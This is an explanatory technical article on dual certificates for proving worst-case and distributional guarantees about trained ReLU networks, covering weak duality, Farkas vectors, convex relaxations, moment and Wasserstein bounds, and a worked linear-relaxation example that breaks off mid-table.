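# Dual certificates for worst-case guarantees on trained neural networks

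## The verification problem and what a dual certificate proves

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in a set, usually an infinite one. One example is that no slight change to a given photograph alters the label an image classifier assigns to it. Another is that a collision-avoidance controller never reports "clear of conflict" while an aircraft ahead is closing in. A dual certificate is one form of such a proof. It is a list of numbers, called multipliers, that combine the equations and inequalities describing the network into an upper bound on its worst behaviour over the whole set. Anyone who has the list can redo the combination and confirm the bound without repeating the search for the multipliers. The idea comes from convex optimisation, and its central theorem on linear inequalities goes back to a 1902 paper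 by Gyula Farkas.

### Networks, input sets and specifications

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers x through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(s) = max(0, s). Writing z₀ = x, layer i computes

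sᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, then zᵢ = ReLU(sᵢ),

and the last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training chooses the weights and biases. Verification starts afterwards and treats them as constants, so the network is a fixed and fully known function f.

That function is made of very many linear pieces. Each ReLU unit is either active (its input is positive and passes through unchanged) or inactive (its output is zero). Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses this to describe a network with N units as a union of polyhedra (regions with flat sides), one for each of the 2ᴺ possible activity patterns. Many patterns never occur, but there can still be so many pieces that nobody checks a large network one piece at a time.

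A guarantee also needs an input set X and a specification. X contains the inputs over which the guarantee is to hold. The specification is a score g(x), computed from the network's output, that is positive exactly when the behaviour on x is unacceptable. For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from a reference image by at most some small ε at each pixel. If i is the correct label and j a wrong one, the score is g(x) = fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x), which is positive when the network's output for the wrong label is higher than for the correct one. Each wrong label has its own score, and a verifier can treat them one at a time.

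Other specifications come from engineering knowledge of the task. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, a set of networks for airborne collision avoidance. Each network reads five measurements of an intruding aircraft's position and motion and picks one of five advisories. The engineers who designed the software wrote down properties it should have. In one of them, X is the set of situations in which the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and the unacceptable output is "clear of conflict". Image tasks rarely have such precise specifications, because nobody has a mathematical definition of the images a classifier will meet in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. In either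 case, a proof covers only inputs in X.

The verification problem is then to show that

max g(x) over all x in X is at most 0.

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) posed the verification problem as a search for the largest violation. Many other papers minimise a safety margin instead, which is the same problem with the sign of g reversed.

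### Why testing cannot settle the question

Testing evaluates g at finitely many inputs. A single input with g(x) > 0 is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. No number of passing tests can prove that g(x) ≤ 0 everywhere on X, because X has infinitely many points.

Attack algorithms improve the odds of finding a bad input by searching for inputs that increase g, often by following its gradient. But an attack may still stop well short of the true maximum. Dvijotham and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers called networks robust after testing them with weak attacks, only for stronger attacks to break them. Every input tried gives a lower bound on the worst case, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

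The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this asymmetry. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earned nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers generally did not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagreed, they asked the one reporting a violation for its counterexample and ran it. This works well for catching a false proof when another tool refutes it, but would miss one that no other tool refuted, and verifiers do contain bugs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) gives such bugs as the reason for attaching evidence to the answer "no violation exists" as well.

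### Weak duality

The evidence is easiest to see for a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Let v be the list of unknowns, and suppose we want to bound cᵀv over all v that satisfy Av ≤ b. Each row of A and b is one inequality. Choose one multiplier for each row, none of them negative, so that the weighted rows add up to the objective: λ ≥ 0 and λᵀA = cᵀ. Then for every v that satisfies the constraints,

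cᵀv = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb.

The inequality holds because the rows of Av ≤ b remain valid when multiplied by non-negative numbers and added together. This is weak duality, and the vector λ is a dual certificate for the bound λᵀb. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) defines a dual certificate this way. The bound is valid even if λ is not optimal, though a poor choice of λ makes it looser.

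Take a small case: maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. Give the first constraint the multiplier 2 and the second the multiplier 1:

2(x + y) + 1·x = 3x + 2y ≤ 2·4 + 1·2 = 10.

So 3x + 2y never exceeds 10. The point x = y = 2 satisfies all the constraints and reaches exactly 10, so no better bound exists. If the specification counted any value above 10 as unacceptable, the score would be g = 3x + 2y − 10, and the pair (2, 1) would prove that its maximum is at most zero. A worse choice, 3 on the first constraint and 0 on the second, gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12. Since y is not negative, it follows that 3x + 2y ≤ 12, which is correct but two units above the true maximum.

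Weak duality also holds without linearity. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, prove the general version in two lines, here turned round to suit a maximum. To bound F(v) subject to hᵢ(v) ≤ 0, form the Lagrangian

L(v, λ) = F(v) − Σ λᵢhᵢ(v), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

When v satisfies the constraints, the sum is zero or negative, so L(v, λ) is at least F(v). The unconstrained maximum of L over v is therefore an upper bound on the constrained maximum of F. The multiplier for an equality constraint hᵢ(v) = 0 can have either sign, because its term is zero whenever the constraint holds.

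Dvijotham and colleagues applied Lagrangian duality to neural networks. Their constraints are the network's own equations linking each layer to the one before. These equations hold on any real run of the network, so all the multiplier terms are zero and the Lagrangian equals the score. Dropping the equations, while keeping known limits on each unit's range, splits the maximisation into small separate problems that a computer can solve quickly. The resulting bound is valid for every choice of multipliers, so an engineer can stop optimising them at any time and keep the best bound found so far.

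Strong duality holds when the best multipliers give a bound equal to the true maximum, as (2, 1) did above. For linear programs, it holds whenever the constraints have a solution. For other convex problems, Boyd and Vandenberghe give a sufficient test called Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies every constraint and satisfies the nonlinear inequalities strictly. There is no such general guarantee for non-convex problems, including those involving ReLU networks.

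### Farkas vectors

A certificate can also take the form of a refutation. Instead of bounding 3x + 2y, suppose that it reaches 11 somewhere, and add that claim to the constraints as −3x − 2y ≤ −11. Multiply the first constraint by 2, the second by 1 and the new one by 1, and add:

2(x + y) + x − 3x − 2y = 0 ≤ 8 + 2 − 11 = −1.

The unknowns cancel and leave 0 ≤ −1, so no x and y can satisfy all the inequalities together. The earlier multipliers (2, 1), with one more entry for the claim being refuted, form a Farkas vector. The same sum refutes any target above 10. It cannot refute 10 itself, where it gives only 0 ≤ 0, because x = y = 2 attains that value.

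Farkas' lemma states that whenever a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution, a weighted sum of this kind refutes it. For any finite system Av ≤ b, exactly one of two things is true: the system has a solution, or there is a vector λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. The calculation just made shows that both cannot hold, and the deeper part of the lemma is that one of them must. Gokavarapu shows that d + 1 non-zero multipliers are enough for a system with d unknowns.

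Isac and colleagues work through a small network with two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and prove that its output y cannot lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The first ReLU unit receives x₁ − x₂. The second receives −2 times the first unit's output, and produces y. Suppose both units are active. Combining the network's equations with the coefficients −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0 shows that the second unit's input equals −2x₁ + 2x₂. (Some coefficients are negative because they multiply equations.) Over the permitted inputs that is at most −4 + 2 = −2, but an active unit needs an input of at least 0. If the first unit is inactive, x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0, but it is always at least 1. If the second unit is inactive, y is 0, which is below 0.25. These three cases cover every possibility.

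### The certificate as a separating hyperplane

The constraints of the two-variable program enclose a four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). The line 3x + 2y = 10 touches this region only at (2, 2), and the forbidden region 3x + 2y ≥ 11 lies on the other side of the line. The multipliers show how to build the line from the constraints. Its coefficients (3, 2) are 2 times (1, 1), from the first constraint, plus 1 times (1, 0), from the second. In more dimensions the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space in two. A dual certificate for a network is a hyperplane with every behaviour the network can reach on one side and the unacceptable region on the other.

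A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Two non-empty convex sets with no point in common always have a hyperplane between them, and if both are closed and one is bounded, some hyperplane between them touches neither. Without convexity, a separating hyperplane may not exist. For example, a ring and the point at its centre don't intersect, but no straight line has the ring on one side and the point on the other. The reachable outputs of a ReLU network form a union of polyhedra, which could surround an unacceptable region in the same way.

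When g is a linear function of the output, replacing the set of possible outputs with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, does not change the maximum of g. For all but small networks, however, the hull is too complicated to write down. Verifiers instead use a convex relaxation, an easier problem whose feasible set is a larger convex set that they can describe and that contains every behaviour of the real network. The usual relaxation gives each ReLU unit its own convex region of allowed input–output pairs. If the relaxation and g are both linear, a certificate exists exactly when the larger set also does not intersect the unacceptable region.

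### Soundness, completeness and the relaxation gap

The full argument from multipliers to network has two steps:

true maximum of g ≤ maximum of g over the relaxation ≤ bound from the multipliers.

The first inequality holds because the relaxation includes everything the real network can do, and the second holds by weak duality. If the number on the right is at most zero, so is the one on the left. The difference between them is the relaxation gap. Part of it may come from poor multipliers, and further optimisation can remove that part when strong duality holds for the relaxed problem. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved that strong duality holds for relaxations that treat a network layer by layer, under mild conditions on the functions that bound each activation. The rest of the gap comes from the relaxation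 itself, and no choice of multipliers can reduce it.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. Dual certificates give soundness by construction, provided that the relaxation contains the network and the arithmetic is right. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Definitions of completeness vary slightly. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, require that a complete solver never return "unknown" and never report a false violation, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Methods that rely on one relaxation are sound and incomplete, and Dvijotham and colleagues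 describe their own in those words. The complete methods that Salman and colleagues survey have running times that can grow exponentially.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

Finding a certificate means choosing a relaxation, computing limits for every unit in the network and then optimising over a vector with at least one multiplier for each constraint. Salman and colleagues note that the limits alone can require solving millions of smaller problems, because practical networks can have millions of units. Little of that labour matters to someone who receives the result. Gokavarapu's checking procedure for a Farkas vector consists of three tests: that no multiplier is negative, that the weighted rows cancel to zero, and that the weighted right-hand sides add up to a negative number. With fractions in place of rounded decimals the tests are exact. The solver that found the vector may be enormous,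 badly written or wrong about other things, and the vector is still a valid refutation of the system if it passes. (A checker must also confirm that the inequalities describe the right network.)

Checking a certificate is fast relative to the certificate's length. A single vector is short, but a proof that splits the problem into cases needs a vector for each case, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units. Isac and colleagues observe that a method for giving every safe network a short proof would show that NP = coNP, an open question in complexity theory that most researchers expect to be resolved in the negative.

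### What a failed certificate means

If the best bound is 1/2, the specification remains unproved, but the bound is not evidence that the network is unsafe. Two small examples show why. In both, the input x ranges from −1 to 1, and the standard relaxation of a ReLU unit over that range allows any output up to (x + 1)/2.

First let g be the difference between two identical units that both receive x. The true score is always 0, so the specification holds, but the relaxation treats the units separately. At x = 0 it allows the first unit to output 1/2 while the second outputs 0. The relaxed maximum is therefore 1/2, and by weak duality no multipliers can bring the bound below it. Now let g be the output of a single unit minus 1/2. The relaxed maximum is again 1/2, and the network reaches it at x = 1, so the specification fails. A bound of 1/2 is therefore not enough to tell whether a network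 meets its specification.

The relaxed problem still gives an input to try. Running the first network at x = 0 gives a score of 0, so the violation existed only in the relaxation. Running the second at x = 1 gives 1/2, so x = 1 is a real counterexample. If the input is harmless, the verifier has found neither a proof nor a violation and should return "unknown".

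## Certificates that cover a whole class of input distributions

Some networks fail on a few inputs that are possible but very rare, so g(x) ≤ 0 cannot be proved on the whole input set. An engineer may still want to prove that failures are rare under every input distribution the system might meet. A distribution class is the set of distributions that a guarantee must cover. Duality can produce such guarantees by assigning some of the multipliers to known facts about the distribution, such as its mean. The resulting bound holds for every distribution that fits those facts.

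### Every distribution on a set

Suppose we know only that a distribution P draws all its inputs from X. The expected score under P is an average of values that g takes on X, so it cannot exceed the largest of them:

E_P[g(x)] ≤ max g(x) over all x in X.

A point mass (Dirac distribution) on the worst input always produces that input, so it makes the two sides equal. The worst expected score over all distributions on X is therefore the score of the worst single input. A pointwise certificate proves that max g ≤ 0, so the failure probability is zero under every distribution on X, including one that an adversary chooses after studying the network.

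The reduction also works in the other direction. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) express ordinary image robustness as a problem about a class of distributions, which contains one point mass for each image within ε of the reference image.

The worst-case failure probability over all distributions on X is either 0 or 1. If a single input in X fails, the point mass on that input fails with probability 1, so nobody can prove a limit such as 1% for the whole class. To prove that failures are possible but rare, we have to know more about P than that its inputs lie in X. The argument also requires a quantity that averages over inputs, such as an expected score or a failure probability. It does not apply to the variance of a deterministic network's output, which is zero under every point mass and largest under a distribution that divides its probability between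 two inputs.

### Classes limited by moments

A moment is the expected value of a known function of the input, such as the input's mean or mean square. Let φ(x) be a list of such functions, and let the class contain every distribution on X with E[φ(x)] = m. We want the largest failure probability in the class. The unknown is the distribution, and the failure probability and the moments are linear in it, so this is a linear program with infinitely many unknowns.

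The dual has one multiplier for each moment, collected in λ, and another, λ₀, for the rule that probabilities add up to 1. As *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) explains, it has a constraint at every point x:

λ₀ + λ·φ(x) ≥ 1 wherever g(x) > 0, and λ₀ + λ·φ(x) ≥ 0 everywhere else.

So the function on the left must lie on or above the indicator of unacceptable behaviour, which is 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere. Taking expectations of both gives

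P(g(x) > 0) ≤ λ₀ + λ·m.

This is weak duality again, now for a whole class of distributions.

Suppose an input feature t, such as the size of a sensor error, is never negative and has mean 1, and that the network can fail only when t ≥ 20. The function t/20 is never negative and is at least 1 when t ≥ 20, so it is never less than the failure indicator, which is 1 when the network fails and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1/20, so the failure probability is at most 5% under every distribution of t with this mean. *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2013) traces this bound, Markov's inequality, to a problem whose solution Chebyshev gave and his student Markov proved, and notes that it is the best bound available from the mean alone. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) gives the distribution that attains it, in which t is 20 with probability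 1/20 and 0 otherwise. This distribution has mean 1, and a network that fails at t = 20 fails 5% of the time.

That distribution has variance 19. If we also know that the variance is 1, it no longer belongs to the class, and the dual function may include a term in t². Take

q(t) = (19t − 18)² / 362².

Since q is a square, it is never negative. It equals 1 at t = 20 and increases from there, so it is never below the indicator. We can write 19t − 18 as 19(t − 1) + 1. Since t − 1 has mean 0 and mean square 1, the expected value of (19t − 18)² is 361 + 1 = 362, and the bound is 362/362² = 1/362, or about 0.28%. This is Cantelli's inequality for a threshold 19 standard deviations above the mean. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) derive the general version in the same way in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*.

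A two-point distribution also attains this bound. It sets t to 20 with probability 1/362 and to 18/19 with probability 361/362. Its mean is (20 + 342)/362 = 1, and its variance is 361/362 + 1/362 = 1, where the first term comes from the point at 20. Each worst-case distribution puts all its probability at the points where its dual function equals the indicator. These points are 0 and 20 for t/20, and 18/19 and 20 for q.

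Li and colleagues derived the exact bound when the fourth moment is also limited. If t is measured in standard deviations from its mean and its fourth moment is at most 3, the value for a normal distribution, their formula gives 2/(360² + 2) = 1/64,801 for the same threshold. The two-point distribution that attains 1/362 has a fourth moment of about 360, so any limit above that leaves the bound unchanged.

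The certificate assumes that the moments are right, and moments estimated from data carry error. But the inequality between q and the indicator doesn't depend on the distribution, so an engineer can reuse q with more cautious moments. With mean 1 and variance 2, the expected value of q is 723/362², so the bound is 0.55%.

### Proving the inequality for a network

The example assumed that the network never fails when t < 20, but a certificate needs a proof of this. In general, the multipliers define the set of inputs where λ₀ + λ·φ(x) < 1, and the certificate needs a proof that g(x) ≤ 0 on all of it. This is the verification problem for a single input set, and for most networks the proof has to come from a convex relaxation.

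The relaxation gap then raises the bound on the failure probability. Suppose the network is safe for all t < 20, but the relaxation proves this only for t < 10. The bound that uses only the mean rises from 5% to 10%, and the bound that also uses the variance rises from 1/362 to 1/82.

The moment problem also gets harder when inputs have many coordinates. Li and colleagues can always prove that a non-negative polynomial in one variable is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares, but deciding whether a polynomial in several variables is non-negative is intractable in general. Some cases are still tractable. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* reports that one semidefinite program (a convex optimisation problem over matrices) gives the best bound if we know only the mean and covariance and quadratic inequalities define the failure event. If the inputs must also be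 non-negative, finding the best bound is NP-hard even when the failure region is a single convex polyhedron, and the failure region of a ReLU network is usually a union of many polyhedra.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) combines the network and the mean and covariance of its input in one certificate. The certificate covers every input distribution with that mean and covariance. It bounds the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average score over the worst fraction ε of cases. If this average is at most zero for every distribution in the class, the network fails with probability at most ε under each of them.

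The certificate consists of two matrices of multipliers. One describes a quadratic function of the input, and the other combines quadratic inequalities that every ReLU unit satisfies. Kishida adds these to a matrix for the specification and requires the sum to be negative semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic form is never positive. This relaxation of the network proves the pointwise inequality, that the score is at most the quadratic function at every input. A second calculation, which uses only the mean and covariance, then shows that the worst-case tail average of the quadratic function is at most zero.

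Kishida tried this on a classifier of 8 × 8 images of digits with 32 hidden units and 98% test accuracy, using ε = 0.2 and the mean and covariance of the images of "6", then checked the result on samples from six families of distributions. In the worst fifth of samples, the average margin in favour of "6" was 6.45 for uniform inputs and 4.28 for normal ones, but −0.09 for Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails. A certificate that covered the margin for the whole class would rule out a negative value. Sampling error could explain a value this close to zero. Another possible explanation is that the certificate bounds a quadratic expression in the outputs and not the margin.

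Mean and covariance also constrain the distribution only weakly when the input has many coordinates. For 64 pixels, the squared distance of an input from the mean, scaled by the covariance, averages 64 under every distribution in the class. By Kishida's formula, its average over the worst fraction ε of inputs can reach 64/ε, which is 320 at ε = 0.2. Under a normal distribution, most values lie between about 39 and 89, but the certificate also has to cover distributions with far heavier tails.

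### Distributions close to a data set

A distribution class can use all the information in a data set instead of only its moments. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) considers every distribution within a fixed distance ρ of the data. Let Q be the distribution that picks one of the recorded inputs at random, and let c(z, z₀) be the cost of changing z₀ into z, for instance the squared distance between them. The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is the lowest average cost of turning Q into P by moving probability. The class, called a Wasserstein ball, contains every P with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

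Let ℓ(z) be a loss. If it is 1 on failures and 0 elsewhere, the expected loss is the failure probability. Choose a multiplier γ ≥ 0 for the distance limit, and define

h(z₀) = max over z of [ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀)].

This is the highest loss an adversary can reach from z₀ after paying γ for each unit of cost. The definition guarantees that ℓ(z) ≤ h(z₀) + γc(z, z₀) for every pair of points. Averaging over the cheapest way of moving Q to P gives

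E_P[ℓ] ≤ E_Q[h] + γW(P, Q) ≤ E_Q[h] + γρ.

Every γ gives a valid bound. Sinha and colleagues state that the best γ gives the exact worst case when ℓ and c are continuous. This replaces the search over all distributions with a search over one number, γ, and a separate maximisation at each recorded input.

Those maximisations are difficult because a search for the best z, like an attack on a network, can stop short of the maximum and leave the bound too low. Sinha and colleagues therefore look for conditions that prevent this. If the gradient of ℓ changes at a rate of at most L, the cost curves upwards at a rate of at least 1, and γ is larger than L, then ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀) is strongly concave in z. Such a function has a single peak, which gradient ascent can approach as closely as required.

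This condition excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients jump, and Sinha and colleagues prove that the maximisation is NP-hard for such networks. They recommend smooth activations instead, but these still require a proof that the concavity holds everywhere. In their experiments, they computed second derivatives only at the training points, which leaves the curvature between those points unchecked. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Their reported numbers are good estimates of the worst case, but they are certificates only if someone proves a bound on L that holds for all inputs.

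Pointwise certificates offer another way to bound h that works for ReLU networks. Suppose they guarantee that no failing input lies within cost d of any recorded input. With γ = 1/d, moving a recorded input to a failure gains 1 but incurs a penalty of at least γd = 1, so h(z₀) = 0 at every recorded input. The failure probability is then at most ρ/d for every distribution in the ball. If a fraction α of the recorded inputs have no certificate, counting them as failures gives a bound of α + ρ/d. Markov's inequality is the special case where all the data lie at t = 0 and the cost is the change in t. With ρ = 1 and d = 20, the bound is again 5%.

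Adding random noise can also make the loss smooth. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to the input and averages the loss over it. If the original loss lies between 0 and M, the gradient of the averaged loss changes at a rate of at most 2M/σ², whatever the network's activations. This limit holds for all inputs, so a large enough γ makes the problem concave even for a ReLU network. With little noise, γ has to be very large, because the limit is 200M at σ = 0.1. The guarantee applies to the noisy classifier. Yang and colleagues estimate the average from a finite number of noise samples and the maximum by gradient steps, so their computed values still need error bounds.

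All these bounds concern distributions near the recorded data. To cover the distribution that produced the data, Sinha and colleagues add an error term that shrinks as the sample grows, and the resulting bound holds with high probability. They warn that the term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. As an alternative, they apply the dual to a test set, which gives a guarantee about distributions near those examples.

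### Concave certificates

A newer approach avoids the maximisation over inputs by first determining how fast the loss can grow. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) defines a rate function Δ(t), the largest possible increase in loss at any recorded input when that input moves a distance of at most t. An adversary that can move inputs by ε on average might move every input by ε and gain up to Δ(ε), but it might gain more by moving a few inputs a long way and leaving the rest alone. Chu's upper bound covers both strategies. It is the value at ε of the least concave majorant of Δ, which is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above Δ.

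In the sensor example, with all the data at t = 0, Δ(t) is 0 for t < 20 and 1 for t ≥ 20. Its concave majorant, the lowest concave curve above this step, is the line t/20 until t = 20 and stays at 1 after that. At ε = 1 it gives 5%. The line t/20 is also the dual function from Markov's inequality.

Chu also proves a lower bound on the worst case, which equals the upper bound in this example. The theorem doesn't require the loss to be smooth or convex. It also shows when no finite guarantee exists. For a linear model with squared error and a limit ε on average distance, the worst expected loss is infinite for any positive ε, because moving ever smaller fractions of the data ever farther can keep the average distance within ε while the expected loss grows without bound. If the limit applies to each input's distance instead of the average, the problem becomes the familiar pointwise one, with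 a small region around each recorded input.

Computing Δ exactly is usually intractable for a deep network. Chu replaces it with an "adversarial score", a concave function that bounds how far each layer can spread two inputs apart, and combines the layers' scores into one for the network. This gives an upper bound on Δ without any search. But for linear layers and ReLU units, the score is the same as the Lipschitz bound, which multiplies the distance between the inputs by the layer's largest slope. So for a plain ReLU network, the bound is no tighter than the one from the older method of multiplying the layers' slopes together.

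The improvement comes from components whose output levels off, such as softmax, attention and normalisation layers. Consider a layer that divides a vector x of n numbers by √(‖x‖²/n + c), where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With c = 10⁻⁵ and n = 100, the Lipschitz bound allows two inputs at distance 1 to have outputs 316 apart. Chu's score allows about 20, close to the largest separation the layer can produce. At distance 0.01 the two methods nearly agree, at 3.16 and 3.12, so the advantage depends on how large a shift the certificate has to cover.

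### Multipliers that are functions

Moment certificates use a single function of the input that lies above the indicator of failure. Proving that it lies above requires analyzing the whole network at once. The functional Lagrangian of Berrada and colleagues splits this proof across the layers by choosing a function for each one. It also handles networks that are themselves random, such as Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution, and dropout networks that switch off units at random during prediction.

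Write x₀ for the input, x₁ to x_K for the outputs of the K layers, and g(x_K) for the score of the final output. Choose any functions λ₁, …, λ_K. For a network with two layers, the score can be written as

g(x₂) = λ₁(x₁) + [λ₂(x₂) − λ₁(x₁)] + [g(x₂) − λ₂(x₂)],

because everything except g(x₂) cancels. Now take expectations and find the largest possible value of each part separately. For the last part, this is a maximum over possible outputs x₂. For the middle part, it is a maximum over x₁, with λ₂ averaged over any randomness in the second layer. The first part requires the largest expected value of λ₁(x₁) over the input distributions in the class. The sum of the three maxima is an upper bound on the expected score, because a real run of the network has to use the same x₁ and x₂ throughout. More layers add more terms like the middle one.

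Only the first part involves the distribution class. The other maxima range over single points, for the same reason that point masses are the worst distributions on a set.

Berrada and colleagues prove that the bound is sound for every choice of functions and that, when the specification is an expected score, some choice makes it exact. That choice sets λ_K to g and each earlier λₖ(x) to the expected final score once layer k has produced x. Every part except the first then contributes zero, and the first is the original problem. Evaluating the bound with these functions is therefore as hard as solving the original problem, which is NP-hard in general.

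Practical versions restrict the functions to a simple family. With linear functions and a deterministic network, the method reproduces the Lagrangian dual of Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues. Certain quadratic functions reproduce a known semidefinite dual. For random input noise, Berrada and colleagues add an exponential term to λ₁, because its expected value reflects how quickly the noise's tails fall off.

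In *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) had already combined a network dual with an exact probability calculation. They studied networks that take an ordinary input and a normally distributed random vector z. For fixed multipliers, their upper bound on the score is linear in z, so the probability that the bound is positive follows from the normal distribution's tail formula. They then added the probability that z falls outside the box where the bound is valid. The result holds for every ordinary input in a set, but for only one distribution of z. They used it to bound the predictions of a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, with a failure probability of at most 1%.

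Berrada and colleagues tested their method mainly on detectors of unfamiliar images. These detectors flag an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's highest confidence is low. A detector's AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random ordinary one, so random guessing gives 50%. The certified AUC is a proven lower bound on the AUC when an adversary may slightly alter the unfamiliar images.

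| Task | Bound propagation | Functional Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout network trained on CIFAR-10, pixel changes up to 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% |
| Digit network, every noise distribution in a class | 5.4% | 23.2% |

The baseline was bound propagation, which passes bounds on the activations through the network layer by layer. In the dropout experiment, bound propagation gave no guarantee. The certified AUC of 29.5% was a large improvement on that, but it was still below the 50% expected from guessing. Attacks lowered the AUC to 67.4%, so the true worst case was between 29.5% and 67.4%.

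The digit experiment covered a true class of distributions. The noise on each pixel stayed within ±0.04 and satisfied a limit on its tails, and the analysis assumed that the noise was independent across pixels. Linear functions certified only 5.6%, so nearly all the improvement came from the exponential term. The tail limit excluded very little, because any mean-zero noise within this range satisfies it. The exponential term could use independence, which makes it unlikely that the noise on many pixels pushes the score in the same direction. A change in lighting or a deliberate attack affects many pixels together, so it falls outside the class.

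In 2021, Berrada and colleagues named two limits of their method. It depends heavily on the quality of the bounds for intermediate layers, and it requires distributions with bounded support, which rules out normal noise unless its tails are cut off. Later work addressed parts of the problem with other tools. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, which cites the functional Lagrangian, splits the problem into cases. Kishida's certificates allow unbounded inputs, but the digit classifier in that work had 32 hidden units, compared with 9,972 neurons in the digit network of Berrada and colleagues.

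## Linear relaxations of ReLU networks and the bounds they give

Most certificates for ReLU networks come from the same linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU unit by a few linear inequalities. The relaxed problem is a linear program, so any admissible multipliers give an upper bound on the score. The main methods differ in how they look for good multipliers. A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to show how they work:

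y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

If x₁ is larger than x₂, the ReLU adds the difference and y = x₁. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₂. So the network computes the maximum of its two inputs, and y never exceeds 1. If the specification forbids outputs above a limit c, the score is y − c, and a verifier needs an upper bound on y.

### Bounding each neuron's input

The relaxation of a ReLU neuron depends on the range of its input. The lower limit l and upper limit u of this range are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. The simplest way to compute them is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges forward through the network one operation at a time. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 1 + 1 = 2.

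This bound is valid but twice the true maximum, because it adds the largest value of x₂, which is 1, to the largest output of the ReLU, which occurs when x₂ = 0.

Intervals are exact for the first layer. If X is a box that extends ε in each direction from a point x̂, a neuron with weights w and bias b has

l = wᵀx̂ + b − ε‖w‖₁ and u = wᵀx̂ + b + ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In deeper layers, intervals ignore the fact that all neurons depend on the same inputs, and the ranges widen quickly. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, treat each neuron's input as if it were the network's output, and bound it from above and below with the same dual method that they use for the final score. They work forward from the first layer, because the bounds for each layer depend on those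 for the layers before it.

If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active on all of X, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive on all of X. The ReLU is already linear in both cases, so only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need a relaxation.

### The triangle relaxation

Let s be the input of an unstable neuron and z its output. Between l and u, the graph of the ReLU runs along the horizontal axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The convex hull of this bent line is the triangle with those three corners:

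z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

Salman and colleagues credit this relaxation to Ruediger Ehlers, who proposed it in 2017. No smaller convex set contains the graph, so a tighter relaxation has to constrain several neurons jointly.

The size of the triangle depends on the pre-activation bounds. At s = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value up to −ul/(u − l). This limit is 1/2 for the range from −1 to 1, and 1 for the range from −2 to 2. Loose bounds in early layers therefore make the relaxation looser in all later layers.

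### The linear program and its multipliers

The relaxed version of the example is to maximise x₂ + z subject to s = x₁ − x₂, the limits on x₁ and x₂, and the three sides of the triangle. The upper side is z ≤ (s + 1)/2. These multipliers prove a bound of 1.5:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| z − s/2 ≤ 1/2 (upper side of the triangle) | 1 |
| s − x₁ + x₂ = 0 (the network's equation) | 1/2 |
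| x₁ ≤ 1 | 1/2 |
| x₂ ≤ 1 | 1/2 |

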